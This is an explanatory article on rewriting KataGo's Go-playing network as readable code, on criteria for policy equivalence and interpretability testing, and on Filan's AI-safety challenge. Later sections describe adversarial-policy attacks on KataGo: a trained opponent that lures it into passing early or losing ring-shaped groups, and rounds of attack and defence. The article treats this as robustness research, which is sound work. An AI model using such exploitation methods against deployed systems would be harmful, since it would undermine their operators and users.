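# Rewriting a trained neural network's play as a readable program: what counts as the same policy

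## What is being asked when someone proposes rewriting a learned player by hand?

The strongest programs for go, chess and similar games get their skill from neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose constants come from an automatic training process. Anyone with the file can run such a program, but nobody can yet fully explain how it picks its moves, and reading the constants does not help. Rewriting a learned player by hand means writing a second program that plays as the first one does, in ordinary code that a person can follow.

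In May 2021, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan publicly challenged readers of the Alignment Forum, a site for discussing AI safety research, to know everything that the best go program knows about go (Filan 2021, *Challenge*). He wrote that someone who succeeded could predict how the program would respond to an unfamiliar strategy, such as an opponent who mimics its moves, without playing the game out. They could also write a new program that "plays go just like that go bot, without copying over all the numbers".

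Entrants had to understand the current best program, or one whose measured strength was hard to tell apart from the best. Someone who understood a program that had been the best at any point after the post would get a "silver medal". Entrants could even build their own, more comprehensible program, provided that it was the best. The program they had to understand could therefore change over time. For example, KataGo's training site lists a switch to a larger network for generating training games in January 2022, and a major release in 2026 added support for transformers, the network design behind today's language models.

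### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and each tries to hold more of the board than the other. KataGo was the best publicly available Go program when Filan wrote. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, by KataGo's creator David Wu (2019), describes how the program works in enough detail to show what a rewrite would have to replace.

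A policy is the rule that gives a player's move, or its probabilities over moves, in each position. Every player has one, even a beginner. In KataGo, a neural network supplies the policy. The network takes as input 18 yes-or-no facts about each point on the board, such as whether a stone is there, and ten other numbers for things like the rules in force. Two of its outputs matter here. The policy head gives a probability for each possible move, and the value head estimates who will win.

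The largest network in Wu's 2019 run has 20 blocks of multiplication and addition between its input and output. The constants in those blocks are the weights, or parameters, and they are "the numbers" in Filan's challenge. An ordinary block works on 256 grids of intermediate values and passes them through two filters in turn, each of which mixes every point with its neighbours. One filter has 9 × 256 × 256, or 589,824, weights, so the forty filters in 20 such blocks have roughly 24 million.

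Training, rather than a person, set KataGo's weights. KataGo started from random play and learned from games against itself (self-play), with no human games to imitate. On about a quarter of its turns, it searched ahead at length before moving and stored which moves the search favoured. It also stored the winner of each game. Training then adjusted the weights to bring the policy head's probabilities closer to the search results and the value head's estimates closer to the actual outcomes. The updated network guided the next batch of games only after winning at least 100 of 200 test games against its predecessor. Wu's main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games.

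The looking ahead is called search, and here the program is quite readable. KataGo grows a tree of possible continuations by repeated trials, called playouts. Each playout starts from the current position and walks down the tree, at every step taking the move *c* with the highest score on this formula:

$$V(c) + 1.1 \cdot P(c) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1 + N(c)}$$

*V(c)* is the average evaluation of the positions reached so far through that move, *P(c)* is the probability that the policy head gave it, and *N(c)* is the number of playouts that have tried it. The second term gives a bonus to moves with a high probability and few playouts. After 100 playouts from a position, a move with probability 0.5 and 49 playouts gets a bonus of 0.11, and so does an untried move with probability 0.01. The search therefore favours the moves that the policy head rates as most probable at first,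 but it eventually tries unlikely moves too, and it stops favouring a probable move if its evaluations turn out badly.

The raw network, meaning the trained network choosing a move in one pass without any of this, is a much weaker player. The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating, on which a gap of *D* points stands for expected odds of 10^(*D*/400) to 1. When KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's go program, the result implied a lead of 69 points, give or take 36. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated the ratings of a later KataGo network on the scale used for human professionals:

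| Player | Estimated Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Raw network | about 2738 (weak professional) |
| Same network, 8 playouts a move | about 3063 (top 500 in the world) |
| Top-ranked human at the time | 3845 |
| Same network, 512 playouts a move | about 4500 |

Taken literally, the difference between the first and last rows means that the raw network would win about one game in 25,000 against the same network with search. Nobody doubts that the gap is large, but the exact figures are somewhat uncertain because Wang and colleagues derived them from a chain of comparisons between programs. This method assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by a predictable margin, and their own main result violates that assumption.

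"The go bot" is thus at least two players with one set of weights, and a rewriter has to say which of them the new program should match. Wu wrote the search and the rules of the game by hand, along with some of the go-specific facts in the input, such as whether a player can capture certain stones by an unbroken series of threats. A person can already read those parts as a program, but the network is still opaque. It also overlaps with the search, because training pushes the policy head towards the search's conclusions, so the weights hold the condensed results of many past searches.

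### Why Filan wanted it

Filan's reason concerned AI safety more than go. He argued that, on several views, building human-level AI safely depends on understanding what its neural networks compute, and that people basically lack this understanding. He thought a concrete task would work better than thinking about the nature of understanding until it became clear.

Go programs suited the purpose because they plan. Most work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, had dealt with networks that perceive, such as image classifiers, and Filan wanted a case where identifying visual detectors would not be enough. Go also has some theory that researchers can use, such as the symmetries of the board and a good account of the endgame. He also listed drawbacks, including that someone who succeeded might learn how to build very capable AI without deep learning. He asked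 anyone who learned this not to tell the world.

Wang and colleagues have since given a partial answer to Filan's example of the mimicking opponent. They wrote a simple program, Mirror Go, that reflects the opponent's last move across a diagonal of the board, and played it against KataGo. Once they had stopped the raw network from passing too early, Mirror Go won only very occasionally, and it did not work well against a player with even four steps of search. They learned this by playing the games, which Filan's condition rules out.

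They also found a far more effective strategy by training an opposing network against KataGo for about a million games, until it learned to lure KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. This network won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat it. Strong human players could then learn the trick and use it. The example shows how demanding Filan's first corollary is, because someone who knew the program in his sense should have been able to describe the weakness beforehand, from an understanding of the network alone.

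### The dispute over what a bot "knows"

Much of the thread under Filan's post is an argument about the word "know". Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, asked Filan to restate the challenge without it. Ngo defined knowing something as having a mental model that fits reality fairly well and from which one can fairly easily extract that thing. By that standard, a trained network knows a lot about go, in roughly the way that a dog knows a lot about running. The program that trains the network does not know the rules of go, even though they are written into it.

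Filan disagreed about the training program. Because it simulates games and determines the winner, it seemed to him to contain a model of go from which one could easily read off the rules. Ngo answered that this was too simple to call a mental model, and that by such a lenient standard rocks would know the laws of physics. He compared it with quicksort, a standard procedure for sorting lists. One can say that quicksort "knows how to sort", but "quicksort sorts lists" is more informative and doesn't suggest a mind.

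A commenter called ESRogs raised a different difficulty. Suppose the best go bot is an instruction to train a network for a million years and then play with it. At the start, that bot knows less about go than a human beginner. Filan replied that the bot knows what the trained network knows, and that perhaps a bot knows different things at different times. The job would then be to work out what it always knows and to find a quick way of learning what it knows at a given moment. KataGo with search is a mild case of the same problem, since what it finds out about a position in 512 playouts may not be in the weights before the search begins.

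Filan told another commenter that he meant propositional knowledge, or more exactly belief. The correction matters because some of the beliefs a rewriter would have to reproduce are false. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues ran 250 games between the raw network and an opponent trained to trick it into passing, and the network passed and lost in 247 of them. After the network's last move, the value head's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99.5 per cent in every game. On average, the network predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move away from losing by about 86. A program that plays just like that network has to make the same mistake, even though a perfect student of go would not.

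Under questioning, Filan agreed that he should probably rewrite the post. He said it was not obvious to him that the target was realistic. He thought it would require a "massive heroic effort" and would be surprised if it took fewer than ten person-years. He had no private information that made success more likely than it first appears. Shortly afterwards he added that his thoughts were not really settled. He did not withdraw the challenge, and he still thought the knowledge should cover everything in the network that resembles an athlete's instinct, even if it took the form of many statements like "in case *y*, it is a good idea to do *x*".

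This argument weakens the corollary about writing a program from scratch less than it weakens the challenge the corollary came from, because we can ask whether two programs play alike, and whether one contains the other's numbers, without deciding whether either knows anything.

### Sameness, copying and readability

The commenters nevertheless often misunderstood one another, because the sentence about a new program raises three separate questions: what it takes for two programs to play the same way, what counts as copying, and whether the result is short enough for a person to read. Answering one does not settle the others, as three imaginary entries show. A duplicate of KataGo's file plays identically but is only a copy. A network trained from scratch, with no access to the old weights, copies nothing and may reach the same Elo rating, but it chooses different moves in many positions and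 is no easier to read. A list giving KataGo's move in every position would match its play perfectly, and anyone could look up a move, but go has around 10^172 possible positions, so nobody could write the list down, let alone learn from it.

Filan would accept an inexact description of what the program does in response to given strategies if it captured the relevant details. Donald Hobson, the commenter who pressed him hardest on this point, took "just like" to mean move for move. He imagined a group of people training a second system like AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that came before KataGo, with slightly different settings and a different random seed, the arbitrary number that initializes a computer's random choices. Their system would play about as well as the first but often make different moves. On the strict reading, they have failed to make a program that plays just like AlphaGo,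 although they may understand go and go programs as well as the first team did.

Hobson's position on copying follows from the same case. If the exact moves depend on a seed that somebody took from a birthday, a rewriter can't work it out from understanding go and can match the original only by copying the number. Filan ruled out copying all the numbers but let the rewriter use a computer, provided the rewriter had written the program it ran. Many cases in between remain unclear, such as whether a person may write a training program and let it fit new weights to the old network's moves.

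People disagreed most about how long the rewritten player would have to be. A commenter called Nisan thought that nobody could hold everything a good bot knows in mind at once, but hoped it could be shortened to something like a one-year course for professional players. Nisan's reasons were that part of what the weights contain is not knowledge and could be dropped, and that the rest might be shorter when expressed in human concepts. Another reader replied to Filan that the useful part may be a weighted sum of thousands of board features, whose coefficients have no reason to be compressible. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested a weaker requirement, under which the result could be gigantic as long as a person could understand each piece of it, as one can with the tables of perfect play for chess endgames. Ngo suspected that writing down enough statements to cover a network's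 instincts would amount to reviving the hand-coded AI of earlier decades.

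## When do two programs have the same policy?

Donald Hobson took "just like" to mean the same move every time. Weaker readings suit different uses of the new program. Here A is the original program, B is its replacement, and A(*s*) is the move A makes in position *s*. The table lists the main readings, roughly from strict to loose. The first six rows describe kinds of behavioural equivalence, which is judged only by what the programs do. The last row is strict in another way, because it concerns how they arrive at their moves.

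| Criterion | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Same move in every legal position | A(*s*) = B(*s*) for every position that the rules allow |
| Same move in every reachable position | A(*s*) = B(*s*) for every position that A can meet, whatever its opponent does |
| Same move probabilities | In each position, A and B give every move the same probability, or nearly the same |
| Same up to moves of equal value | A(*s*) and B(*s*) lead to the same result if both sides play perfectly afterwards |
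| High fidelity | A(*s*) = B(*s*) in a large share of a stated set of positions |
| Equal playing strength | A and B have the same expected score against stated opponents |
| Same internal computation | The intermediate steps of B correspond to those of A |

A position has to include everything that affects the program's choice. If the program uses the last few moves as well as the stones on the board, one arrangement of stones can count as several positions.

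### A game with ten counters

A much smaller game than go shows how two programs can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of ten, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who faces four counters loses against good play, because the opponent can always take whatever remains. A player who faces eight also loses, because the opponent can always bring the pile down to four. From any other number, the only winning move is the one that leaves a multiple of four.

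A player is perfect if it never gives away a won position. On eight of the ten pile sizes, such a player has only one move it can make. On 4 and 8, every move loses against good play, so a perfect player may make any of the three possible moves. This gives nine perfect players that don't choose at random. Let A be the one that always takes one counter from 4 and 8, and B the one that always takes three.

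Suppose programs A and B each move first. Both take two of the ten counters, leaving eight. Whatever the opponent does, they next face seven, six or five counters and leave four, then face three, two or one and take the rest. They never face four or eight counters, so they make the same move in every position they meet, against every possible opponent. But if the opponent moves first and takes two, they face eight counters, and A leaves seven while B leaves five.

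A and B therefore fail the strictest criterion, and whether they pass the next one depends on who moves first. A position counts as reachable here if A's own play can lead to it against some opponent. The rules would let a first player face eight counters, by taking one and seeing the opponent take one, but a perfect first player never gets there. If two non-random programs agree on every reachable position, their games against any given opponent are identical, because the first difference would have to come in a position that both had reached by the same moves, and they agree there. What B does elsewhere can't affect a game from the normal starting position, but it does affect somebody who uses B to analyse other people's games.

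A and B also satisfy the equal-value criterion everywhere, but they are not equally strong against an imperfect opponent. An opponent who moves first and chooses every move at random leaves eight counters one time in three. A then loses only if the opponent finds the winning move twice in a row, a one-in-nine chance. B loses if the opponent finds it once, because B later takes three counters from four and the opponent must then take the last one and win. Overall, A loses one game in 27 and B loses one in nine, which is a gap of about 205 Elo points between two perfect players. Against a perfect opponent, they would score the same. The equal-value criterion assumes perfect play after the move, so it doesn't measure how hard the opponent's winning reply is to find.

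The equal-value test is harder to apply in go. Nobody knows the true value of most positions, so a tester has to rely on a strong program's estimates. The tester must also decide whether value means who wins or by how many points, since a program that is 30 points ahead can give away ten without changing the winner. If A is imperfect, B has to lose the same winning positions that A loses, though not necessarily by the same blunder. When KataGo's raw network passed too early and lost, a replacement that made a different losing move would have met this criterion, but one that played correctly would not have.

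### Random choice, rounding and search budget

Comparing single moves works only for a program that always makes the same move in the same position. Suppose a program facing eight counters takes one, two or three with equal probability. An exact copy, running separately, will make a different move two times in three. In general, the probability that two independent runs agree is the sum of the squares of the move probabilities. A tester can fix the random seed, but then the match depends on a number that has nothing to do with the game. Comparing the move probabilities makes more sense.

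There are two common measures. With π_A(*a* | *s*) for the probability that A gives to move *a* in position *s*, the total variation distance (TV) and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) are

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi_A(a \mid s) - \pi_B(a \mid s)\right|, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \sum_a \pi_A(a \mid s)\,\log_2 \frac{\pi_A(a \mid s)}{\pi_B(a \mid s)}$$

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that A and B give to the same set of moves. It is also the lowest rate of disagreement the programs can achieve by sharing random numbers. If A takes one, two or three counters with probability 1/3 each, and B does so with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the total variation is 1/6. The KL divergence is about 0.08 bits, which is the average evidence from one of A's moves that A made it rather than B.

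If A plays a move once in a thousand times and B never plays it, that move adds very little to the total variation but makes the KL divergence infinite. This is a reason to prefer KL where a rare move might be disastrous.

Close probabilities don't guarantee the same move either. Suppose two programs always play their highest-rated move. If one rates two moves at 0.51 and 0.49 and the other rates them at 0.49 and 0.51, they play different moves, although the distance between them is only 0.02. If the second program instead rates them at 0.99 and 0.01, the programs play the same move but their probabilities are far apart. That difference matters when a search uses the probabilities. In KataGo's formula, the bonus for an untried move is proportional to its probability, so a move rated at 0.49 starts with 49 times the bonus of a move rated at 0.01. Two networks that always rate the same move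 highest could therefore lead the search to examine different lines and choose different moves.

Anyone claiming that B plays like KataGo also has to say how much KataGo searches, since the same weights give different policies with different amounts of search. A limit in playouts is better than a limit in seconds, because a time limit makes the policy depend on the computer's speed. A match at one limit also doesn't imply a match at another. For example, in the counters game, a search through every continuation plays perfectly regardless of the network's output, so two very different networks could both produce perfect players.

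Rounding causes a smaller problem. Computers store a network's numbers to limited precision, and graphics processors may add them in a different order on different runs, which changes the last digits. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), a study of how to recover a network's weights from its outputs, allows for this by defining two networks as (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent if their outputs differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs. Some of the recovered networks met this standard with ε at 2⁻⁴⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and δ at one in a billion.

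Even a small shift in scores, within the tolerance, can change the program's move when two moves are almost tied. If no move's score shifts by more than ε, the choice can change only where the two best scores are within 2ε of each other. A fair test could ignore disagreements in those positions and count all the others.

### Fidelity and playing strength

Most practical comparisons use fidelity, which is how often the substitute chooses the original's move on a stated set of positions. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, gave a general definition while studying how an attacker might copy a commercial model by sending it questions. For positions drawn from a distribution *D*, and counting only the top choice, it comes to

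$$\text{fidelity} = \Pr_{s \sim D}\left[A(s) = B(s)\right]$$

Fidelity is how often the copy gives the same answer as the original, while accuracy is how often it gives the correct answer. The two goals conflict whenever the original makes mistakes, because a faithful copy repeats them. The strictest definition of "same policy" requires agreement on every possible input, which gives a fidelity of 1 whatever inputs are used to measure it.

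Anything short of that depends heavily on *D*. Jagielski and colleagues trained classifiers for small pictures of clothing several times on the same data, with the same starting weights and the same order of examples, so that only irregularities in the graphics processor could make the results differ. Agreement was only 93.7 per cent on ordinary test pictures, 73.6 per cent on pictures altered to mislead the classifier, and 65.7 per cent on random noise.

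These were image classifiers, so the percentages don't carry over to go, but two lessons do. Repeating the original training exactly may not reproduce the original program, so a rewriter who falls a little short of full agreement may have done no worse than someone who had the whole training recipe. And high agreement on visited positions, the ones a player meets in its games, is weak evidence of agreement on the odd positions a hostile opponent might steer it into.

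Even on visited positions, small disagreements add up over a game. Suppose that B differs from A on 1 per cent of moves, independently each time. The chance that B makes the same choice 100 times running is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.366$$

or about 37 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of an identical game, B could differ on only about one move in 2,000.

Real disagreements may well not be independent. The same 1 per cent rate could mean that B differs from A exactly once in every game, so that no game is identical, or that B differs on every move of one game in a hundred, so that 99 per cent of games are identical. It therefore helps to report the share of whole games that match as well as the fidelity figure. After the first difference, B may also be in positions that A would not have reached, where the measured fidelity no longer applies and further errors can accumulate.

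Interpretability researchers at OpenAI met the same problem when they tried to turn an image network into readable code. One of them thought rounding made an exact match of inputs and outputs nearly impossible, and proposed a looser working definition, under which a readable network is faithful if it can be swapped in for the original with no effect on final accuracy. The researchers could round weights or delete those that had no effect, but they did not want a readable approximation.

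The definition is practical, but it allows more disagreement than it seems to. Two classifiers that are each right 90 per cent of the time can disagree on up to 20 per cent of inputs if they make their mistakes on different inputs. A drop-in replacement for KataGo's network would have to supply move probabilities and estimates of who is winning that the existing search could use without losing strength. Someone who wanted it to make KataGo's particular mistakes would also need to check its fidelity.

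Equal playing strength is a still weaker requirement. B needs only the same expected score as A against the chosen opponents, and it can play different moves throughout, as strong chess programs often do. An Elo rating reduces those scores to one number, so two programs with the same rating may have quite different weaknesses. The attacking network that beat KataGo lost to human amateurs, so a program's results against one group of opponents don't reliably predict its results against another.

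### The same moves by the same steps

None of these criteria require B to compute its moves the way A does. Three programs for the counters game could make the same move in every position even if one divides the pile by four and takes the remainder, another looks up the move in a ten-line list, and a third searches through every continuation.

Cognitive scientists faced this question before interpretability researchers did, because they write programs that give the same answers as people and want to know whether the programs reach them the same way. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished weak from strong equivalence. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, by the philosopher David Buller, calls two procedures weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. To be strongly equivalent, they must also pass through matching states. On any system that can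 run both, each intermediate state of one procedure has exactly one counterpart in the other, and whenever one procedure goes from state *S*₁ to state *S*₂, the other goes between their counterparts.

Buller takes an example from another philosopher, Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. It might be calculating

$$(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)(n-5) + n$$

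or it might be calculating the same product and then adding 2*n* − *n*. The answers are always equal. Flanagan was willing to accept both formulas as explanations of the computer's behaviour. Buller objects that they are incompatible claims about what happens inside it, since for the input 6 only the second procedure calculates 12 along the way.

A psychologist can't open up a person and look for the 12, but timing sometimes helps. Buller describes an experiment, published by Saul Sternberg in 1966, in which people saw a list of one to six digits and then said whether another digit had been on it. They took longer to answer when the list was longer, but the digit's position in the list made no difference, which suggests that they went through the whole list even after finding it. A search that stopped at the right digit would have given the same answers with different timings. In *Constraining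 Functional Architecture*, a chapter of *Computation and Cognition*, Pylyshyn (1984) named a form of strong equivalence "complexity equivalence", and reaction times are evidence for it.

His 1998 class notes, *What is Cognitive Science?*, make a similar point with a calculator. If it takes longer to compute the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, but adds large and small numbers equally fast, the explanation has to refer to its method. Faint printing, by contrast, has an electrical or mechanical explanation.

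Timing is of little use for a raw go network, which performs the same amount of arithmetic in every position. Researchers can do better by reading and even changing the network's intermediate numbers, but they have to decide what counts as a step. Pylyshyn argued that "every algorithm implicitly presumes some functional architecture", by which he meant a set of basic operations that need no further breakdown. KataGo's basic operations are multiplications, additions and a few other simple functions. A readable program would use much larger ones, such as deciding whether a group of stones can escape. The steps can't match one for one, so researchers have to specify which groups of numbers inside the network correspond to which variables in the program.

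### Testing for the same computation

Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a correspondence is good. The program abstracts the network if a change to one of the program's variables has the same effect as the corresponding change inside the network. Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions, which work as follows in the counters game.

Suppose the program divides the pile by four, stores the remainder and takes that many counters. A researcher suspects that certain activations, the intermediate values the network calculates for a given input, hold the remainder. The researcher runs the network on seven counters and records those activations, then runs it on ten counters with the recorded values in place of the new ones. In the program, the same swap replaces a remainder of 2 with a remainder of 3, so the program now takes three counters. If the network's answer also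 changes from two to three, the swap succeeds. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that succeed.

The swap would also score perfectly if those activations held the whole number seven and the later part of the network looked up the right move for seven. A perfect score is therefore consistent with both the remainder program and the ten-line list.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such ambiguities in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example was a network with two layers of three neurons between input and output. It had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They deleted connections and neurons in every possible combination and found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then asked which elementary logical operation each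 neuron in a circuit could stand for. On average, a circuit had about 536 consistent readings, for a total of 45,543.

They also started from algorithms and looked for them in the network. Their method listed 56 ways of building XOR from simpler operations, and they tested two. They found 159 mappings onto the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network in these trials had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping from an algorithm. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. A go network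 has to do far more than compute four functions, which might narrow the choice, but it is also far larger, and nobody can count its circuits. In a network that was larger than those in the trials and distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

Some of this freedom comes from the mapping between network and program. A linear mapping can only rotate and combine activations in fixed proportions, while a non-linear one can be as complicated as its designer likes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the mapping, causal abstraction becomes trivial. Under their assumptions, any algorithm for a task has a perfect mapping onto any network that solves the task. There are five assumptions:

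- The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as go positions do.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so that no information about the input disappears.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

If the activations still contain the whole input, a sufficiently complicated mapping can compute the value of the algorithm's variable from them. When mapping back, it can select activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires. The mapping then performs the algorithm's computation, and the network's own method hardly matters.

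Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show this. The language model had to name the recipient in sentences where one of two people gives something to the other. The candidate algorithm checked the order of the names. With a flexible enough mapping, it reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. Linear mappings came close to 100 per cent only on the fully trained model.

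The theorem proves that a perfect mapping exists, but as the paper acknowledges, it doesn't prove that anyone could learn the mapping from a limited number of examples, or that a learned mapping would work on new inputs. The experiments did use separate test examples, though, so the danger is more than theoretical. Anyone who claims that a readable program follows the same steps as a network should report how complicated the mapping is and show that it fails on an untrained network.

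The usual remedy is to allow only linear mappings, and some evidence supports it. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), no one had yet found a variable that affects a pretrained large language model's behaviour and is stored non-linearly. However, there are clear cases of such variables in small networks trained to repeat sequences. A network trained on the board game Othello seemed to provide another, but later work disputes it. The linear restriction is therefore a reasonable working assumption, but it could be wrong for a particular go network.

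One can also compare two networks without first explaining either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes an algorithm that estimates whether two models share the same explanation, and tests it on toy models and pretrained language models. The algorithm might help establish that two go networks work alike, but it would not produce a readable program.

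### Choosing a criterion

For someone who only wants a strong opponent, equal playing strength is enough, provided that the test includes opponents who look for weaknesses. A player preparing for a match against KataGo needs a program with high fidelity on the positions likely to come up, because a different move of equal value wouldn't show the player what KataGo will choose. If the new program will replace the network inside KataGo's search, it should match the network's move probabilities and its estimates of who is winning. A teacher who sets up arbitrary positions and asks what KataGo would play needs agreement on every legal position, or at least on the kind that teachers set up.

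Filan wanted to predict how the original program would respond to a new strategy. Average fidelity on its past games can't support that, since an unfamiliar strategy leads to unfamiliar positions. The natural criterion is that the two programs agree on every position the original can reach against any opponent, at a stated search budget. Where the original chooses at random, their move probabilities should agree closely, and a tester can excuse disagreements between nearly tied moves whose order rounding might reverse. This standard is very demanding, but it concerns only behaviour, so a rewritten program could meet it with a method that KataGo does not use.

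His wider aim, to understand what neural networks compute, does require some correspondence between the steps. The results of Méloux and colleagues suggest that several programs may pass any test of that correspondence equally well. As they point out, this would matter little to someone who wants to predict or control the network, because any of the programs might do. It matters more for finding out which method the network uses, since there may be no single answer.

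## How can it be tested or proved that two policies match?

The most direct test is to run both policies on many positions and count how often they choose different moves. A few thousand positions can show that the policies rarely differ, provided that later positions resemble the ones in the test. A hostile opponent can deliberately steer the game toward positions that don't resemble them.

### How many positions a test needs

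Suppose that the original program A and its replacement B disagree on a fraction ε of the positions in some distribution *D*. They agree on a randomly chosen position with probability 1 − ε, and on *n* independently chosen positions with probability (1 − ε)^*n*. Since 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε),

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$$

A tester who wants this probability to be at most δ therefore needs

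$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 3,000 positions. If A and B make the same move in all of them, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that they disagree on at most one position in 1,000. If they disagreed more often, they would pass the test less than one time in twenty. The probability that B is good enough may not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on how likely B was to be good enough before the test.

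The size of the game doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,000 positions are as informative for go as for a much smaller game. Raising the confidence by lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 only increases the number of positions needed to about 6,900. A stricter limit on disagreement increases the number more steeply, because *n* grows in proportion to 1/ε. Long identical games require a rate of one mismatch in 2,000 moves, and a tester needs about 6,000 matching positions to establish that rate.

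The positions have to be independent. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by only about one stone, so 3,000 positions from fifteen games are much weaker evidence than one position from each of 3,000 games. A tester can also treat each whole game as a single trial. If 3,000 games match from beginning to end, the same formula gives an upper limit of one in 1,000 for the share of games with any difference.

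The tester must also fix the number of positions in advance and accept the result. A test that allows one mismatch needs about 4,740 positions to support the same conclusion. A programmer who repairs B after each mismatch must test the new version on new positions, since it may match the old ones only because the programmer has seen them. For programs that choose moves at random, the tester can count a mismatch whenever their move probabilities differ by more than a stated tolerance.

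None of this extends beyond *D*. Suppose A and B differ on a type of position that makes up one in a million positions in ordinary games. A sample of 3,000 has about a 0.3 per cent chance of including one, but an opponent who knows how to create such a position could do so in every game. Sampling from all legal positions doesn't solve the problem, because nearly all of them are jumbles of stones that no sensible game would produce. Even if A and B differed on 10^100 positions, those would be less than one in 10^70 of all legal positions.

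### What ordinary games missed in KataGo

KataGo had a weakness of this type in handling ring-shaped groups. Many enthusiasts and professionals had played against the program and analyzed games with it since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before their attack in 2022.

Wang and colleagues' attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's policy head to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a normal search assumes that the opponent plays as the searcher would. They first trained the attacker against an early, weak version of KataGo. As the attacker improved, they moved on to stronger versions and then gave KataGo more search.

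This method first produced the attacker that led the raw network to pass too early, using 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. When they repeated the training against the repaired program, they found the ring attack, using about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

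The ring attacker won all 1,048 of its games against the repaired network playing without search. Search helped KataGo, but even at ten million playouts a move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware, the unrepaired program lost 72 per cent of 50 games. For most of a typical game, the value head estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and it often corrected this estimate only one move before the ring was captured.

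One of the researchers, the go expert Kellin Pelrine, learned the method from the attacker's games and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even when he gave the bot the enormous advantage of nine extra stones at the start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, needed a two-stone advantage to beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. Shin had studied the program for months, and he won the deciding game by playing calmly for territory. The two opponents were different versions of KataGo, but the contrast shows that results in ordinary games are a poor measure of this weakness.

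A faithful copy of the 2022 program would have to misjudge rings as the original does. A rewrite that judged them correctly could still pass a test on thousands of ordinary positions.

One test is to play the attacker against both programs and compare the results. Wang and colleagues played their attacker, which had trained only on KataGo, against two other strong programs. It won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Yet human players have beaten both programs with their own ring attacks. The programs appear to share the general weakness, but the particular moves that exploit it differ. If a supposed copy of KataGo lost only 5 per cent of its games to the attacker, it would be more like an independently trained program than like the original.

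### Why known attacks don't make a complete test

One response is to add ring positions to the test set. KataGo's developers did something similar in training. From December 2022, they started 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions where a ring attack was under way. The old attacker soon stopped working, and a network from May 2023 won all 50 of its games against it at 32 playouts a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new networks, and the attacker won 47 per cent of its games against the same network at 4,096 playouts.

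Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and trained new attackers against each. The table combines the main results from both teams. Each row has a different attacker, trained against that row's program or a close relative of it.

| Program | Defence | Playouts a move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
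| KataGo, May 2023 | Some training games start from ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo, retrained by Tseng and colleagues | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| New program with a transformer network | Different network design | 65,536 | 78% |

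Another attacker found a new weakness in the December 2023 network. It led KataGo to give away two stones in a line of play that depended on taking one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position made the recapture illegal, and a group that had seemed dead came back to life. This attacker won 91 per cent of its games at 512 playouts but did worse when KataGo searched more.

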